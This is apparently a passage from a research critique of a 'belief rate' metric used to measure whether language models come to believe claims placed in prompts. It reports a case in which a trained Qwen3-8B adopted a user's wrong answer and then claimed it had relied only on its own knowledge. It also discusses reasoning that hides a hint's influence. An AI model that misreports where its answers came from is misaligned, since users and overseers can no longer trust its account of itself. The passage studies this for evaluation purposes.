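The belief rate depends on the assumption that a model which cites its prompt doesn't really believe what the prompt says. But people often cite sources for things they believe. Someone who says "the harbour master told me the ferry is cancelled" may be completely convinced because the harbour master said so. If they claimed to remember today's cancellation instead, they would be making up where the information came from, which is no sign of deeper belief. A model can therefore believe a claim and still cite its source. Leaving the source out is closer to a sign that the model treats the claim as general knowledge, which is what Sutradhar and Roger wanted for their purpose.

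A model's silence about the user's suggestion isn't sufficient to show belief either. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the question is which character Patrick Duffy played in the television series *Dallas*. Without a suggestion, the trained Qwen3-8B correctly answered Bobby Ewing all four times. When the user suggested J.R. Ewing, it gave that answer and reported relying only on its own knowledge. Of 50 omissions that Zhou and colleagues examined, 32 were of this kind. The model may have been convinced or may merely have agreed, and it could have failed to mention the user in either case.

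Models also differ in how readily they mention a source. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that open-weight models differed by up to 50 percentage points in how often their reasoning acknowledged a hint, and that the rate also varied with the kind of hint. It cites earlier work showing that reasoning can accurately reflect a hint's influence without naming the hint. A difference in belief rate between two models may therefore partly reflect how often each one mentions its sources.

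A better scoring rule would check whether a reply that names the prompt as its source also expresses doubt about the claim. "The system prompt says the ferry is cancelled, so tell the passenger to stay at home" acts on the claim without reservation, whereas "According to the prompt the ferry is cancelled, although it normally runs on Tuesdays" expresses doubt about the cancellation. The belief rate counts both as failures because both name the prompt.
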